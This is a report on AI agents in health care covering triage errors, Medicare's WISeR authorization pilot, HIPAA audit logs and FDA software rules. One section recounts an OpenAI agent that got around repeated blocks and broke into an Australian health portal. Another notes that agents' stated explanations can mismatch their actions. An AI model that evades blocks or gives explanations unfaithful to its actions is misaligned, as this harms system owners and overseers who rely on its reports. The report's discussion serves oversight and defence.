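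An agent with an error rate of 0.07 percent can still miss a fairly large share of the patients who need a person, because few callers do. If the rate applies to all calls, 10,000 calls would produce 77 escalations and 7 errors. If every error was a missed escalation and all 77 escalations were justified, the agent missed 7 of the 84 patients who needed a person, or about 8 percent. If some of the 77 were false alarms, the miss rate would be higher. A hospital should therefore ask how many of the patients who needed escalation the agent missed, as well as the error rate across all calls.

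### Triage by consumer chatbots

Many people take their symptoms to a general chatbot instead. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, gave ChatGPT Health written scenarios. According to Agrawal, it underestimated the urgency of about half the life-threatening emergencies. In cases of respiratory failure and diabetic ketoacidosis, it advised seeing a doctor in a day or two when the patient needed an emergency room. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* notes that the test covered a single point in time and that updates may change the results. The researchers also chose the scenarios to test triage, so the figure doesn't measure how often real users with emergencies get bad advice.

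A chatbot that does well on written scenarios may still fail with real users, who leave out details or misread the answer. In a study described by the University of Oxford (2026), 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios, some with help from a language model. When tested alone, the models identified the condition in 94.9 percent of cases, but people using them did much worse. Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, warned that chatbots can fail to recognize when someone needs urgent help.

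Diaz (2026) reports in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* that a Google agent built for personal health tasks beat the company's general model but had safety gaps in 17 percent of its summaries.

HIPAA usually doesn't cover what a person types into a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT at home. It normally applies to Hippocratic AI, which works for hospitals and health plans, and Agrawal described the law as a starting point for Hinge Health's design. According to the commentary in BMJ, companies released general chatbots without the mandatory safety trials that medicines and regulated devices face. A hospital that hires Hippocratic AI can demand test results and name a nurse to take transferred calls. Someone using a chatbot at home usually has no such nurse, so the chatbot escalates by advising the user to seek help, which the user may not do.

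## AI in insurance authorization

Some AI tools can delay a patient's treatment without interacting with the patient. Prior authorization, an insurer's advance approval of a treatment, is mostly an exchange of documents between a clinic and an insurer, and both sides now use software for it. In January 2026 Medicare, the US public insurance program for people who are disabled or at least 65, began testing AI-assisted reviews in six states. Software may approve a request, but a clinician must review every denial. The companies doing the reviews earn money only when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim.

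### How a request is made and reviewed

In an invented example, a 70-year-old woman has leg pain from a pinched nerve, and her doctor orders a steroid injection near the spine. Her insurer covers it only after four weeks of physical therapy have failed.

1. The clinic's agent reads the order and looks up the insurer's criteria.
2. It searches her chart for evidence on each criterion, such as therapy notes and a scan.
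3. It fills in the form, writes a justification, attaches the documents and submits the request. A staff member may or may not check it first.
4. The insurer's software extracts the facts from the documents and compares them with the criteria.
5. If everything matches, the software can approve the request immediately. Otherwise it passes the case to a clinician, perhaps with a suggested reason for denial.
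6. The clinician approves the request, asks for more information or denies it.

The insurer's software has only the documents the clinic sent, and the clinic learns about the decision only from the letter. Current models are also far from reliable at this kind of work, as GPT-5.5's low score on CHI-Bench showed.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The Medicare pilot is called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. It applies to 13 services in Original Medicare, the version the government runs itself, which had rarely required prior authorization. The services include epidural steroid injections, some knee surgery for arthritis, and skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

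The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) hired one technology company for each state. Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), a doctor can ask the company to approve a procedure in advance. Otherwise, the company reviews the claim after the procedure and before Medicare pays. If the company rejects a request, the doctor can resubmit it as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company.

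*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's Government Accountability Office, describes how a company reviews authorization requests for Medicare. Software may approve a request without human involvement, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review the case before a denial. The company's decision largely determines whether Medicare pays, because the regional claims contractor will deny a claim if its request was rejected.

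It is unclear from published accounts whether any of the six companies uses a language model for these reviews, and therefore whether their systems are agents in the sense used here. CMS asked for "enhanced technologies", a term that covers AI, machine learning and ordinary decision rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records and still describes the algorithms as largely unknown. CMS asked applicants to describe their algorithms, and EFF has released the applications. But these date from the summer of 2025 and would show what a company planned, which may differ from what it runs now.

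### The case for automation

CMS argues that Medicare pays for a lot of care that does patients little good. Its request for applications cites an estimate that 25 percent of US health spending is wasted. Spending on skin substitutes rose nearly 700 percent in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. Unnecessary procedures can also injure patients.

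Earlier programs give some support to prior authorization itself. After Medicare began requiring it for a group of outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatments, spending on them over six months fell from $51 million to $35 million. An evaluation of a similar requirement for repeated ambulance rides found no increase in deaths, hospitalizations or emergency visits. But Medicare reimbursed the contractors that ran these reviews for their costs, so the results don't show what happens when a reviewer earns a share of the savings.

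The main argument for adding AI is speed. CMS cites a pilot at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts in which software handled 88 percent of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time. That would help patients whose requests are straightforward, but it doesn't show how many of the decisions were right. CMS calls the evidence on these technologies "nascent". Commercial insurers make a similar argument for AI. In a survey cited by KFF Health News, 84 percent of them used AI tools, and they have consistently said they don't use AI to deny requests.

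WISeR's effect on spending will be hard to isolate for at least one service, skin substitutes. Medicare introduced a flat price for them the day WISeR began, and Think Global Health reports that this change should cut spending on them by 90 percent. The formula for paying WISeR's review companies adjusts for current prices, but crediting WISeR with the whole drop in spending would greatly overstate what the reviews achieved.

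### The first months

CMS promised decisions within 72 hours. Most of what is known about the results comes from EFF's lawsuit. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March.

| State | Company | Early results |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | CMS learned in late February that no decision letters had gone out |
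| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Its portal missed a deadline that CMS had already extended by a month |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | No CMS warning letter among those released |
| Texas | Cohere Health | No CMS warning letter among those released |
| Washington | Virtix Health | CMS questioned its denial patterns and its blank or incomplete letters |

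Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter said its problems were technical, didn't affect the clinical reviews, and were over by the end of February.

Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and Virtix denied more than it approved. Many of the requests could have been unjustified, the concern that led CMS to choose these services. Clinics new to the process could also have left out documents, or reviewers could have been wrong. We can't tell from the totals which explanation is right. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reported in June that lawmakers were still asking CMS for more data.

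The only approval figure from a company comes from Jeremy Friese, Humata's chief executive, who told KFF Health News that there is an "immediate yes" in 88 percent of cases in which the clinical data support approval. The figure excludes every request that the company considers unsupported, so it is not an overall approval rate. It also implies that the other 12 percent of supported requests have to wait.

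The evidence on delays is stronger. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson reports a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone took four to eight weeks. Before WISeR, patients usually had the procedure done within about two weeks. The state's hospital association ran the survey and has an interest in the result, but CMS describes similar backlogs in its own letters.

### Errors in requests and denials

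Suppose the chart in the example contains a referral for physical therapy, but the patient never went. If the clinic's agent writes that she completed four weeks, the request meets the criterion and the insurer's software may approve it in seconds, perhaps without anyone on either side having compared the request with the chart. The clinic is more likely to catch the opposite error, leaving out therapy she did complete, because a denial gives it a reason to look again.

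Reviewers can also apply criteria too literally. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, had received spinal injections every quarter for years. He told KFF Health News that his clinic wanted him to make an extra visit, a drive of two and a half hours each way, "just to fill out a piece of paper" about how he felt. A reviewer may need evidence that the last injection helped, but Curry could probably have provided it by phone.

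Other denials appear to be plain misreadings. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial cited numbness as a reason to rule out a spinal procedure. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a denial about the middle of the back.

Doctors suspect AI hallucinations in cases like these, but Friese said he hadn't heard of any. A language model could make either mistake, but so could much simpler software. A program that searches for the word "numbness" will find it in "no numbness". A hurried person could also misread the chart.

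Whatever caused them, both errors should have been easy for a clinician to catch by comparing the denial with the request. If the companies followed CMS's rule, a clinician reviewed each denial and missed the mistake, possibly because of automation bias.

In both cases, the doctor noticed the error only after the company had sent the denial. Doctors can catch such errors only if they receive a letter with a specific reason. Virtix's blank letters gave them nothing to check, and doctors in Arizona and New Jersey could not contest decisions at all when the letters were missing.

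### How payment by savings favors denials

For each denial that stands, a company receives a share of what Medicare would probably have paid. The formula is roughly:

payment = s × q × (1 − b) × P

Here P is the average past payment for the service in that region, b is the share of such claims that Medicare denied as unnecessary before WISeR, s is the company's share of the savings, and q is an adjustment for quality. The company's share can reach 20 percent, according to a statement quoted by Courthouse News. At that share, the company would receive $194 for a service that costs $1,000, with a 3 percent past denial rate and no quality penalty.

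A denial that nobody overturns earns $194 whether it was correct or wrong, while a wrong approval earns nothing. The formula therefore rewards only one kind of error, and it gives the same result for a patient who didn't need the injection as for one who needed it and gave up.

CMS limits the company's incentive to deny requests in several ways. The company loses the payment for a denial if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal. It is paid only once per patient and service within 120 days, however many times it denies the request. It also bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission, according to a CMS question-and-answer document. CMS audits the company's decisions and can withhold payments or end the contract.

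The quality penalty is a much weaker deterrent than the threat of losing the contract. EFF found that low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent. Suppose a company makes 10,000 justified denials, then adds wrong ones until it incurs the full 10 percent penalty. About 1,111 wrong denials that nobody overturned would offset the penalty, and any beyond that would increase the company's revenue.

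An automatic approval costs almost nothing, while a denial requires paying for a clinician's time. This expense discourages the company from denying cheap services, but for expensive ones it mainly gives the company a reason to keep each review short.

Private insurers have a related incentive because they keep money they don't spend on care. Truthout describes a 2024 Senate report that found three large insurers disproportionately denied requests for care after a hospital stay. Clinics have the opposite incentive, since they get paid for procedures that go ahead. A clinic that judges its agent only by how many requests are approved may end up with one that overstates how sick patients are.

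### Testing the safeguards

Allowing automatic approvals but not automatic denials is a sensible starting point, because a wrong denial can leave a patient in pain. But the rule doesn't prevent delays. A request that waits 83 days isn't a denial, so no clinician has to review it, but the patient still goes without treatment.

In Ohio, even automatic approval may not have led to quick treatment. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Yet in March one provider reported waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that doctors need to schedule a procedure and get paid. The company may have stopped approving everything by then, or the approvals may have been held up elsewhere in the system. Delays would matter more if WISeR expanded to urgent care. A 2025 planning document that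 EFF obtained included cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions, although CMS said in June that it was not considering changes to the list of services.

Naming the reviewer on each denial would help CMS and doctors check that a suitable specialist had seen the case, though a name alone wouldn't prove that the reviewer had read the chart. It would also reveal reviewers who almost never disagreed with the software. The request for applications requires reviewers to have relevant expertise but doesn't mention naming them on the decision.

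Time per review is a useful check on how carefully clinicians review denials. At ten minutes each, 20,000 denials in three months would take more than six clinicians working full time. At one minute each, one clinician could sign them all by working about 26 hours a week. CMS could compare the companies' staffing with their denials and look more closely at any company whose reviews seemed too fast. Reviewers can make a review look longer by leaving the case open on the screen, and short reviews aren't always careless, since a missing scan takes seconds to spot. But a median of 20 seconds for complex spinal procedures would be hard to defend.

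Appeal rates are a poor warning sign of wrong denials in WISeR because a doctor can't formally appeal a failed request. The doctor first has to perform the procedure, bill for it and have the claim denied, and the clinic or the patient risks having to pay. Suppose 300 of 1,000 denials are wrong, but only 15 cases reach an appeal and 12 of those succeed. Appeals would overturn 1.2 percent of denials, even though 30 percent are wrong. The 80 percent success rate would be a better sign, but it would come from only 15 cases that doctors thought they could win.

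Successful resubmissions are more informative because resubmitting carries less financial risk. CMS requires the companies to report them, but EFF's and Hanson's accounts of the records give no figures for resubmissions or appeals. Some resubmissions succeed only because the clinic added a missing document, so CMS would need to count those separately. The best measure would come from independent clinicians reviewing a random sample of denials without seeing the software's recommendation. CMS could do this in its audits, and publishing the results would answer much of the criticism.

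### State laws on who may deny care

Several states have made human review of denials a legal duty for insurers. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* describes a growing body of such legislation on health plans' use of AI. The wording differs in ways that matter:

- California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or another qualified professional decide that care is not medically necessary. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground.
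- Texas's SB 815, in force since September 2025, bars automated systems from making such a denial "wholly or partly".
- Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical necessity denial individually, use independent judgment, and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

Of the three laws, only California's clearly covers delay, the most common complaint about WISeR. Arizona's law comes closest to banning a signature without a real review, though a regulator would probably need records of review times to enforce it.

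Arizona and Texas are WISeR states, but their laws apply to private insurers, not Original Medicare. A privately insured patient in Phoenix may therefore have a right under state law to a medical director's independent judgment, while a patient there on Original Medicare depends on the terms CMS set for Zyter.

Only CMS, Congress or a federal court could change WISeR. GAO concluded in May that CMS should have first sent Congress the notice that launched the program. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the program, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on December 11, 2026.

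## Access to patient data and the audit log

Patients usually can't tell when an AI agent has read a chart it had no reason to open, and the hospital may not know either unless somebody checks the audit log. HIPAA requires hospitals to keep and examine these logs, but a log designed for human users may leave out facts that matter for an agent, such as which version was running.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

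In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics website that covers Medicare, the country's universal public health program. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers were using an internal model to look up information online. The agent was repeatedly blocked and found a way around the blocks.

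The agent retrieved public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists three other public bodies whose websites or systems were involved, including Victoria's state health department.

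Patients therefore seem to have suffered little or no harm. The slow discovery is more worrying. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
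| August 12 | By now, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI had records of what the agent did, but nobody looked at them closely for weeks. The company found the incident only when it reviewed billions of past runs. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Services Australia might never have found it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents in which its agents took actions nobody intended. It was spending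 over $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for more such incidents.

OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). White writes in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company now reports such incidents immediately and has a system for intervening when it finds its agents capable of unauthorized actions. Australia's government ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

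The prime minister's department also reviewed the response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. The government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for an incident like this one. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that in November the government accepted every recommendation. One is to consider mandatory reporting with a deadline, but no such duty exists yet.

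The incident is weak evidence about how often a hospital's agent would do something similar, because this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. But its task, researching medical spending, was ordinary. A hospital's agent will also be blocked at times, for example when it requests a restricted psychiatric note. The hospital should log refused requests as well as successful ones, since a string of refusals may be the first sign that an agent is trying to get around a block.

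### Agents that nobody approved

A hospital can't review the activity of an agent it doesn't know about. The Imprivata survey of 250 security and AI officials found unapproved AI at 72 percent of health care organizations. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Health care's emerging risk* that 28 percent of the organizations had agents in production and another 44 percent were testing them. The 72 percent figure covers "AI tools or agents", so it also includes staff use of ordinary chatbots without permission. The survey doesn't establish how many hospitals have an unapproved agent that can act.

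An agent can expose patients' data without access to the record system. In the 2024 Ontario breach, the transcription tool, Otter's meeting assistant, joined a meeting through a recurring calendar invitation. According to Bettelheim, it emailed a summary covering seven patients to all 65 people on the invitation. There was no attack, and the software worked roughly as it would after any business meeting. A log of who opened which chart would have shown nothing unusual, because the assistant got its information from the conversation.

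Hospitals therefore have to look for unapproved agents outside the record system. They can check which outside applications staff have connected to their work accounts, which AI services receive traffic from the hospital's network, and which calendar invitees are software. None of these checks would catch a doctor who uses an agent on a personal phone. An approved tool that does the same job may help more than another warning, since it removes much of the reason to use the unapproved one.

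### How an approved agent exposes data

Approved agents can also expose data, even when everyone involved means well. A hypothetical clinic might have 80,000 patients and an agent that handles 120 refill requests a day.

The clinic might let the agent read every chart because that is the easiest setup. When a patient asks for more lisinopril, the agent searches the whole chart for anything relevant and finds notes from a psychiatrist. Its message to the pharmacy then mentions the patient's depression. Narrower access would have prevented this even if the model made the same mistake. It would also limit the damage from a faulty update, which could otherwise expose data from any of the 80,000 charts.

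Another common mistake is opening the wrong patient's chart. Suppose two patients named Maria Garcia attend the clinic, and the agent searches by name and takes the first result. If it picks the wrong chart once in 2,000 requests, this clinic will have a mix-up about every 17 working days. Each mix-up can show a patient someone else's data and put the wrong drug in the draft. Product teams can prevent this by using ordinary code, instead of the model, to match patients to charts. When a patient logs in, the code can attach her record number to the task and reject any tool call that contains a different one. Phone requests are harder, because someone has to establish which Maria Garcia is calling.

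Patient data can also go to a vendor that has no contract to protect it. An engineer might add an outside service that collects error reports, without realizing that each report includes the full text the model was working on. The next time the agent crashes, the service receives part of a patient's chart, even if the model is working correctly.

Some agents save notes from one task to use in the next. This helps with facts such as a pharmacy's Saturday hours, but if the agent saves "allergic to penicillin" in the same place, it may retrieve that fact while working on another patient. The clinic can prevent this by storing clinical facts separately for each patient and clearing the agent's working notes after every task. To test the separation, a team can add an unusual fact, such as a kiwi allergy, to one synthetic patient's record, have the agent work on a second patient straight afterward,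 and search everything it read and wrote during the second task for "kiwi".

Text that an agent reads, such as a faxed letter or a patient's message, can also misdirect it into opening or sending data.

### What HIPAA requires

The audit controls standard in HIPAA's Security Rule, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires hospitals and their business associates to have hardware, software or procedures that "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic protected health information. The standard does not list what a log must contain. Section 164.308 separately requires them to review records of system activity regularly.

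The rule also requires a unique name or number for each user. It defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access", which doesn't clearly include software. A hospital should still give each agent its own identity. If an agent uses a doctor's login, the log will show the doctor reading charts while the doctor was with another patient or asleep.

The minimum necessary standard applies when an agent reads a clinic's own charts, even for treatment, because the treatment exception covers requests to other providers but not a clinic's use of its own records. A refill agent may therefore be exempt when it asks another hospital for a patient's records. The clinic can let the agent read its own charts in full only if it can justify why the task needs them.

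When a vendor is a business associate, its contract must specify how it may use the data and require it to safeguard the data, report unauthorized uses, and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy the data if feasible. If a hospital also wants notice when the vendor changes its model, or a deadline for handing over the agent's logs, it has to negotiate those terms because they aren't required.

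If someone uses or discloses protected health information in a way the privacy rules don't permit, HIPAA presumes a breach. There are narrow exceptions, such as some good-faith mistakes by staff, and the notice rules don't apply to properly encrypted data. Otherwise the hospital must notify patients unless it can show a low probability that the data were compromised. It has to consider at least four factors:

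- what kind of data were involved and how easily someone could identify the patient
- who used or received the data
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed them
- how far the hospital has reduced the risk

The third factor makes detailed logs valuable. If an agent had access to 4,000 charts by mistake but the log shows that it opened 12, the hospital has good evidence that it did not open the other 3,988. Without that log, the hospital may have to notify all 4,000 patients, because it has the burden of proof.

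The hospital must notify patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after it discovers the breach. A breach counts as discovered once the hospital knows about it or would have known with reasonable diligence, so the 60 days can start even if nobody checks the log. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must notify the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) at the same time. It can report smaller breaches once a year.

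These deadlines are rather long for software that can open thousands of charts in an hour. A vendor also has up to 60 days to tell the hospital, and the hospital's own 60 days usually start only then, so a patient might learn of a breach four months after the vendor did. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days after the date by which it had documented the incident. HIPAA didn't apply, but 29 days would have been within its outer limit. A hospital can require faster notice in its contract, such as within 24 hours of the vendor first suspecting a problem.

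Section 164.316 of HIPAA's Security Rule requires organizations to keep their security policies for six years, along with written records of any action or assessment that the rule requires them to document. The section doesn't mention raw audit logs, but keeping an agent's logs for six years is still the cautious choice, because the hospital may need them to support a breach assessment or to answer a patient who asks about past disclosures. Patients can ask for a list of disclosures going back six years, although it leaves out most disclosures for treatment and payment.

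HHS published a proposed revision of the Security Rule in January 2025. Among other changes, it would require encryption in nearly all cases, multi-factor authentication, and a written technology inventory that is updated yearly. Compliance would be required only after HHS issues a final rule and the compliance date arrives, so a product team should check the proposal's status in the Federal Register before designing around it. The inventory is worth keeping even without a final rule because it is the obvious place to list every agent.

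### A log for one refill request

Suppose a patient of the clinic asks for more lisinopril on December 1. A good log has one main entry for the request:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | R-20418, December 1, 2026, 09:14:07 |
| Requester | The patient, logged in to the portal |
| Patient | Record 58213 |
| Purpose | Refill of lisinopril, 10 mg |
| Agent identity | refill-agent-02 |
| Version | Model build of November 9; instructions, version 14; fixed rules, version 6 |
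| Output | Draft order for 90 tablets |
| Reviewer | Dr. Lin, opened 11:02:10, signed 11:03:25 |
| Reviewer's change | Reduced to 30 tablets; added a potassium test |

A second table lists the tool calls made for that request:

| Time | Tool call | Fields read or changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:09 | Read prescriptions | Drug, dose, last fill | 90 tablets filled September 2 |
| 09:14:11 | Read lab results | Potassium, kidney function | Both normal, October 2025 |
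| 09:14:12 | Read allergies | Allergy list | None recorded |
| 09:14:13 | Read psychiatric notes | None | Refused |
| 09:14:15 | Draft order | Order queue | 90 tablets, awaiting review |
| 11:03:26 | Send order, on Dr. Lin's authority | Pharmacy network | 30 tablets sent |

The log should record the values the agent read, or point to a saved copy of them, because charts change. By Friday, a chart may contain a potassium result that wasn't there when the agent read it on Tuesday. But saving values turns the log into a second copy of part of the chart, which the clinic must protect as carefully as the original. Hinge Health reduces this risk by removing identifying details before it stores conversations. A clinic that needs to trace entries to patients could instead keep the record numbers in a separate, more restricted system and let only a few people match them to log entries.

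The log also has to be hard to alter. One method is to give each entry a short digital fingerprint that depends on the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and H is a function that produces a completely different result if any character changes. If someone later edits Dr. Lin's entry, every fingerprint after it will be wrong. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the clinic should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a system this person can't change.

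### Three questions the log can answer

To find out who saw a patient's chart last week, the clinic searches for every log entry about record 58213. Its own log shows the agent's reads on Tuesday morning and Dr. Lin's review. The search must also cover the vendor's log to find the vendor's engineer who opened the saved request on Thursday to investigate an error. If the agent had used Dr. Lin's login, its reads would have appeared as Dr. Lin's.

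Each log entry needs to record which version of the instructions and which exact model build the agent used. Suppose a nurse notices that the agent has been drafting lisinopril renewals for patients whose last potassium test was more than a year ago. The log entry for one of them, R-20418, lists version 14 of the instructions. The team compares it with version 13 and finds that someone shortened the text and deleted the line about yearly tests. The model can change too. A vendor can update it without changing its product name, so the name alone would not show whether the model had changed.

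**Which other patients were affected?** The clinic searches for other requests with the same problem. In this example, version 14 ran for eight working days:

| Search | Requests |
|---|---|
| Handled by version 14 | 960 |
| For a drug that requires a yearly potassium test | 110 |
| Last test more than a year old | 37 |
| Sent without a reviewer ordering the test | 15 |

A nurse can call 15 patients in an afternoon, but staff would have had to open 110 charts if the log had recorded only that the agent "read lab results", without the test dates.

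The clinic can use the same search to measure how often the reviewers catch mistakes. They caught 22 of the 37, or about 59 percent. But 37 cases are a small sample, and the clinic can calculate this rate only for a mistake it has already discovered.

The log records that Dr. Lin had the draft open for 75 seconds, but not whether Dr. Lin read the lab results in that time or whether the patient took the tablets.

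### Why the agent's stated reason is weak evidence

Many agents also write a short explanation of each decision. For R-20418, it might be "Potassium normal, no side effects reported, renewal appropriate." An investigator could easily mistake this for a record of why the agent drafted the order. But a language model generates explanations the same way it generates any other text, and a plausible explanation may not match the computation that led to the decision. Zheng and colleagues saw mismatches between stated reasons and actions in their escalation tests.

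The tool calls are better evidence than the agent's explanation because ordinary code records them. If the log shows that the agent never requested the potassium result, the explanation is false. But a logged request doesn't prove the explanation true. The agent may have retrieved the result and ignored it, perhaps because nearly all the lisinopril requests it has seen ended in a renewal. The explanation can also be true but incomplete, as it is here, because it doesn't mention that the normal result was more than a year old.

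To find out whether the potassium result mattered, the team can rerun the saved request with only that value changed. For example, it could raise the potassium from a normal 4.3 to a dangerous 6.1 and run each version 20 times. If the agent drafts a renewal just as often with the dangerous value, the result probably had little influence on the decision. If it stops drafting renewals, the result matters in this case, although other facts may matter too. The test requires the same model build, so the team should run it before the vendor retires that build.

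The model's explanations are still worth keeping because they give a reviewer specific claims to check, and a mismatch between an explanation and the tool calls is a useful warning. The log should label them as the model's output so nobody later mistakes them for findings.

### Limiting, stopping and undoing an agent's work

Each agent needs its own identity, both for the log and so that the clinic can manage its access separately. If the refill agent and the scheduling agent share an account, the clinic has to give that account every permission that either of them needs. The clinic also can't suspend one agent without suspending the other.

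The clinic can then limit the agent's access to what the task requires. When the patient submits the request, code issues a credential that expires after ten minutes. It lets the agent read the prescriptions, allergies and two lab results in record 58213, and draft one order. Bettelheim quotes Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, recommending a "moat of credentials" that restricts an agent to one task for a specified time.

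Tight limits will sometimes block a legitimate request. For example, a patient's cough may be a side effect of lisinopril, and the agent would need the visit notes to check when the cough began. The agent should then escalate the case or ask for wider access, which code can grant under a fixed rule or a person can approve. The record system, not the prompt, has to enforce the limit. After the Australian incident, it would also be sensible to suspend any agent that receives several refusals in one task and alert a person. The single refusal in R-20418 would not trigger a suspension, but 15 refusals in a minute would.

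A stop switch should work even if the agent doesn't respond to instructions. The most reliable method is to cancel the agent's credentials, so that the record system rejects every tool call. Telling the model to stop is much less reliable, since a long task may continue or a second agent may already have picked up the work. Speed also matters, because an agent that handles 30 requests a minute will process another 600 if staff take 20 minutes to find the person authorized to stop it.

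Stopping an agent suddenly can leave a task half finished. If the agent has canceled an old prescription but has not yet drafted the new one, the patient may run out of tablets. Staff can use the audit log to see which requests were open and finish them by hand. A clinic should practice this on an ordinary weekday and measure the time from the decision to stop the agent until its last successful tool call.

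Rollback can mean restoring the agent's earlier instructions or correcting what it has already done. Returning the agent to version 13 of its instructions takes minutes if the clinic kept a copy, and prevents further mistakes of the same kind, but this doesn't help the 15 patients whose refills have already gone out. Staff have to order the potassium test for them and, if a result is dangerous, contact the patient and cancel the remaining tablets with the pharmacy. Changes to the chart are easier to reverse, provided the log saved the old value as well as the new one. Staff should correct an entry with a visible amendment rather than erase it, because another clinician may already have acted on the original.

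No rollback works for data that have left the hospital, such as the emailed summary in the Ontario breach.

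## United States rules on devices, disclosure and liability

In 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of which clinical software it regulates as a medical device, and the Department of Health and Human Services stopped requiring makers of medical record systems to disclose how their predictive tools work. Both changes leave hospitals to do more of the checking of health care agents, and hospitals already bear most of the cost when a tool harms a patient. Utah has drafted a law that would make whoever controls an agent share that cost and would define what counts as a real review by a clinician.

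### The exemption for decision support

Congress exempted some clinical decision support from device law in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of the exemption. Software qualifies only if it meets all four conditions in the statute:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
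2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's chart or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that person recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, because its maker does not intend anyone to "rely primarily" on them.

The FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing the 2022 version. Most of the important changes concern the condition about recommendations. Under the old guidance, software that gave a clinician one specific answer instead of a list was a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that the new version drops this language. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA now "intends to exercise enforcement discretion".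 Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* explains that the software is still technically a regulated product. The agency is choosing not to enforce the rules, and it could reverse that choice without a new law.

Epinephrine for a severe allergic reaction is a clear case of a single appropriate option, but the choice of a blood pressure drug usually is not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the limits of the new policy remain unclear.

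The FDA also dropped urgency as a reason for software to fail the recommendation condition, according to the National Law Review. Urgency can still matter in practice, because a doctor with 30 seconds to decide has little chance to review the basis for a recommendation.

### Three agents and one cough

Suppose a patient who takes lisinopril writes to her clinic about a dry cough, a common side effect of the drug. The clinic could use any of three agents. The first drafts a reply for the doctor to edit. The second tells the doctor that lisinopril is the likely cause and recommends switching to losartan, which rarely causes a cough. The third cancels the lisinopril and sends a losartan prescription to the pharmacy.

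| Condition | Drafts a reply | Recommends losartan | Changes the prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met | Met | Met |
| Works with medical information | Met | Met | Goes further, by placing an order |
| Advises a professional | Met, if the draft contains advice | Met for a list of options; doubtful for a single answer | Not met |
| Basis open to review | Met, if the doctor can see the sources | Depends on what the doctor sees | Not met |

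Whether drafting software counts as a device depends more on what the draft says than on whether it is labeled "documentation". Software that only drafts appointment confirmations has no medical purpose and is probably not a device, but a reply telling a patient that her cough is harmless contains a recommendation, even though it looks like ordinary correspondence. Covington describes a similar case from the guidance, in which software turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnosis. The FDA may choose not to regulate such a tool if a clinician is in the loop and the software does not analyze the scan.

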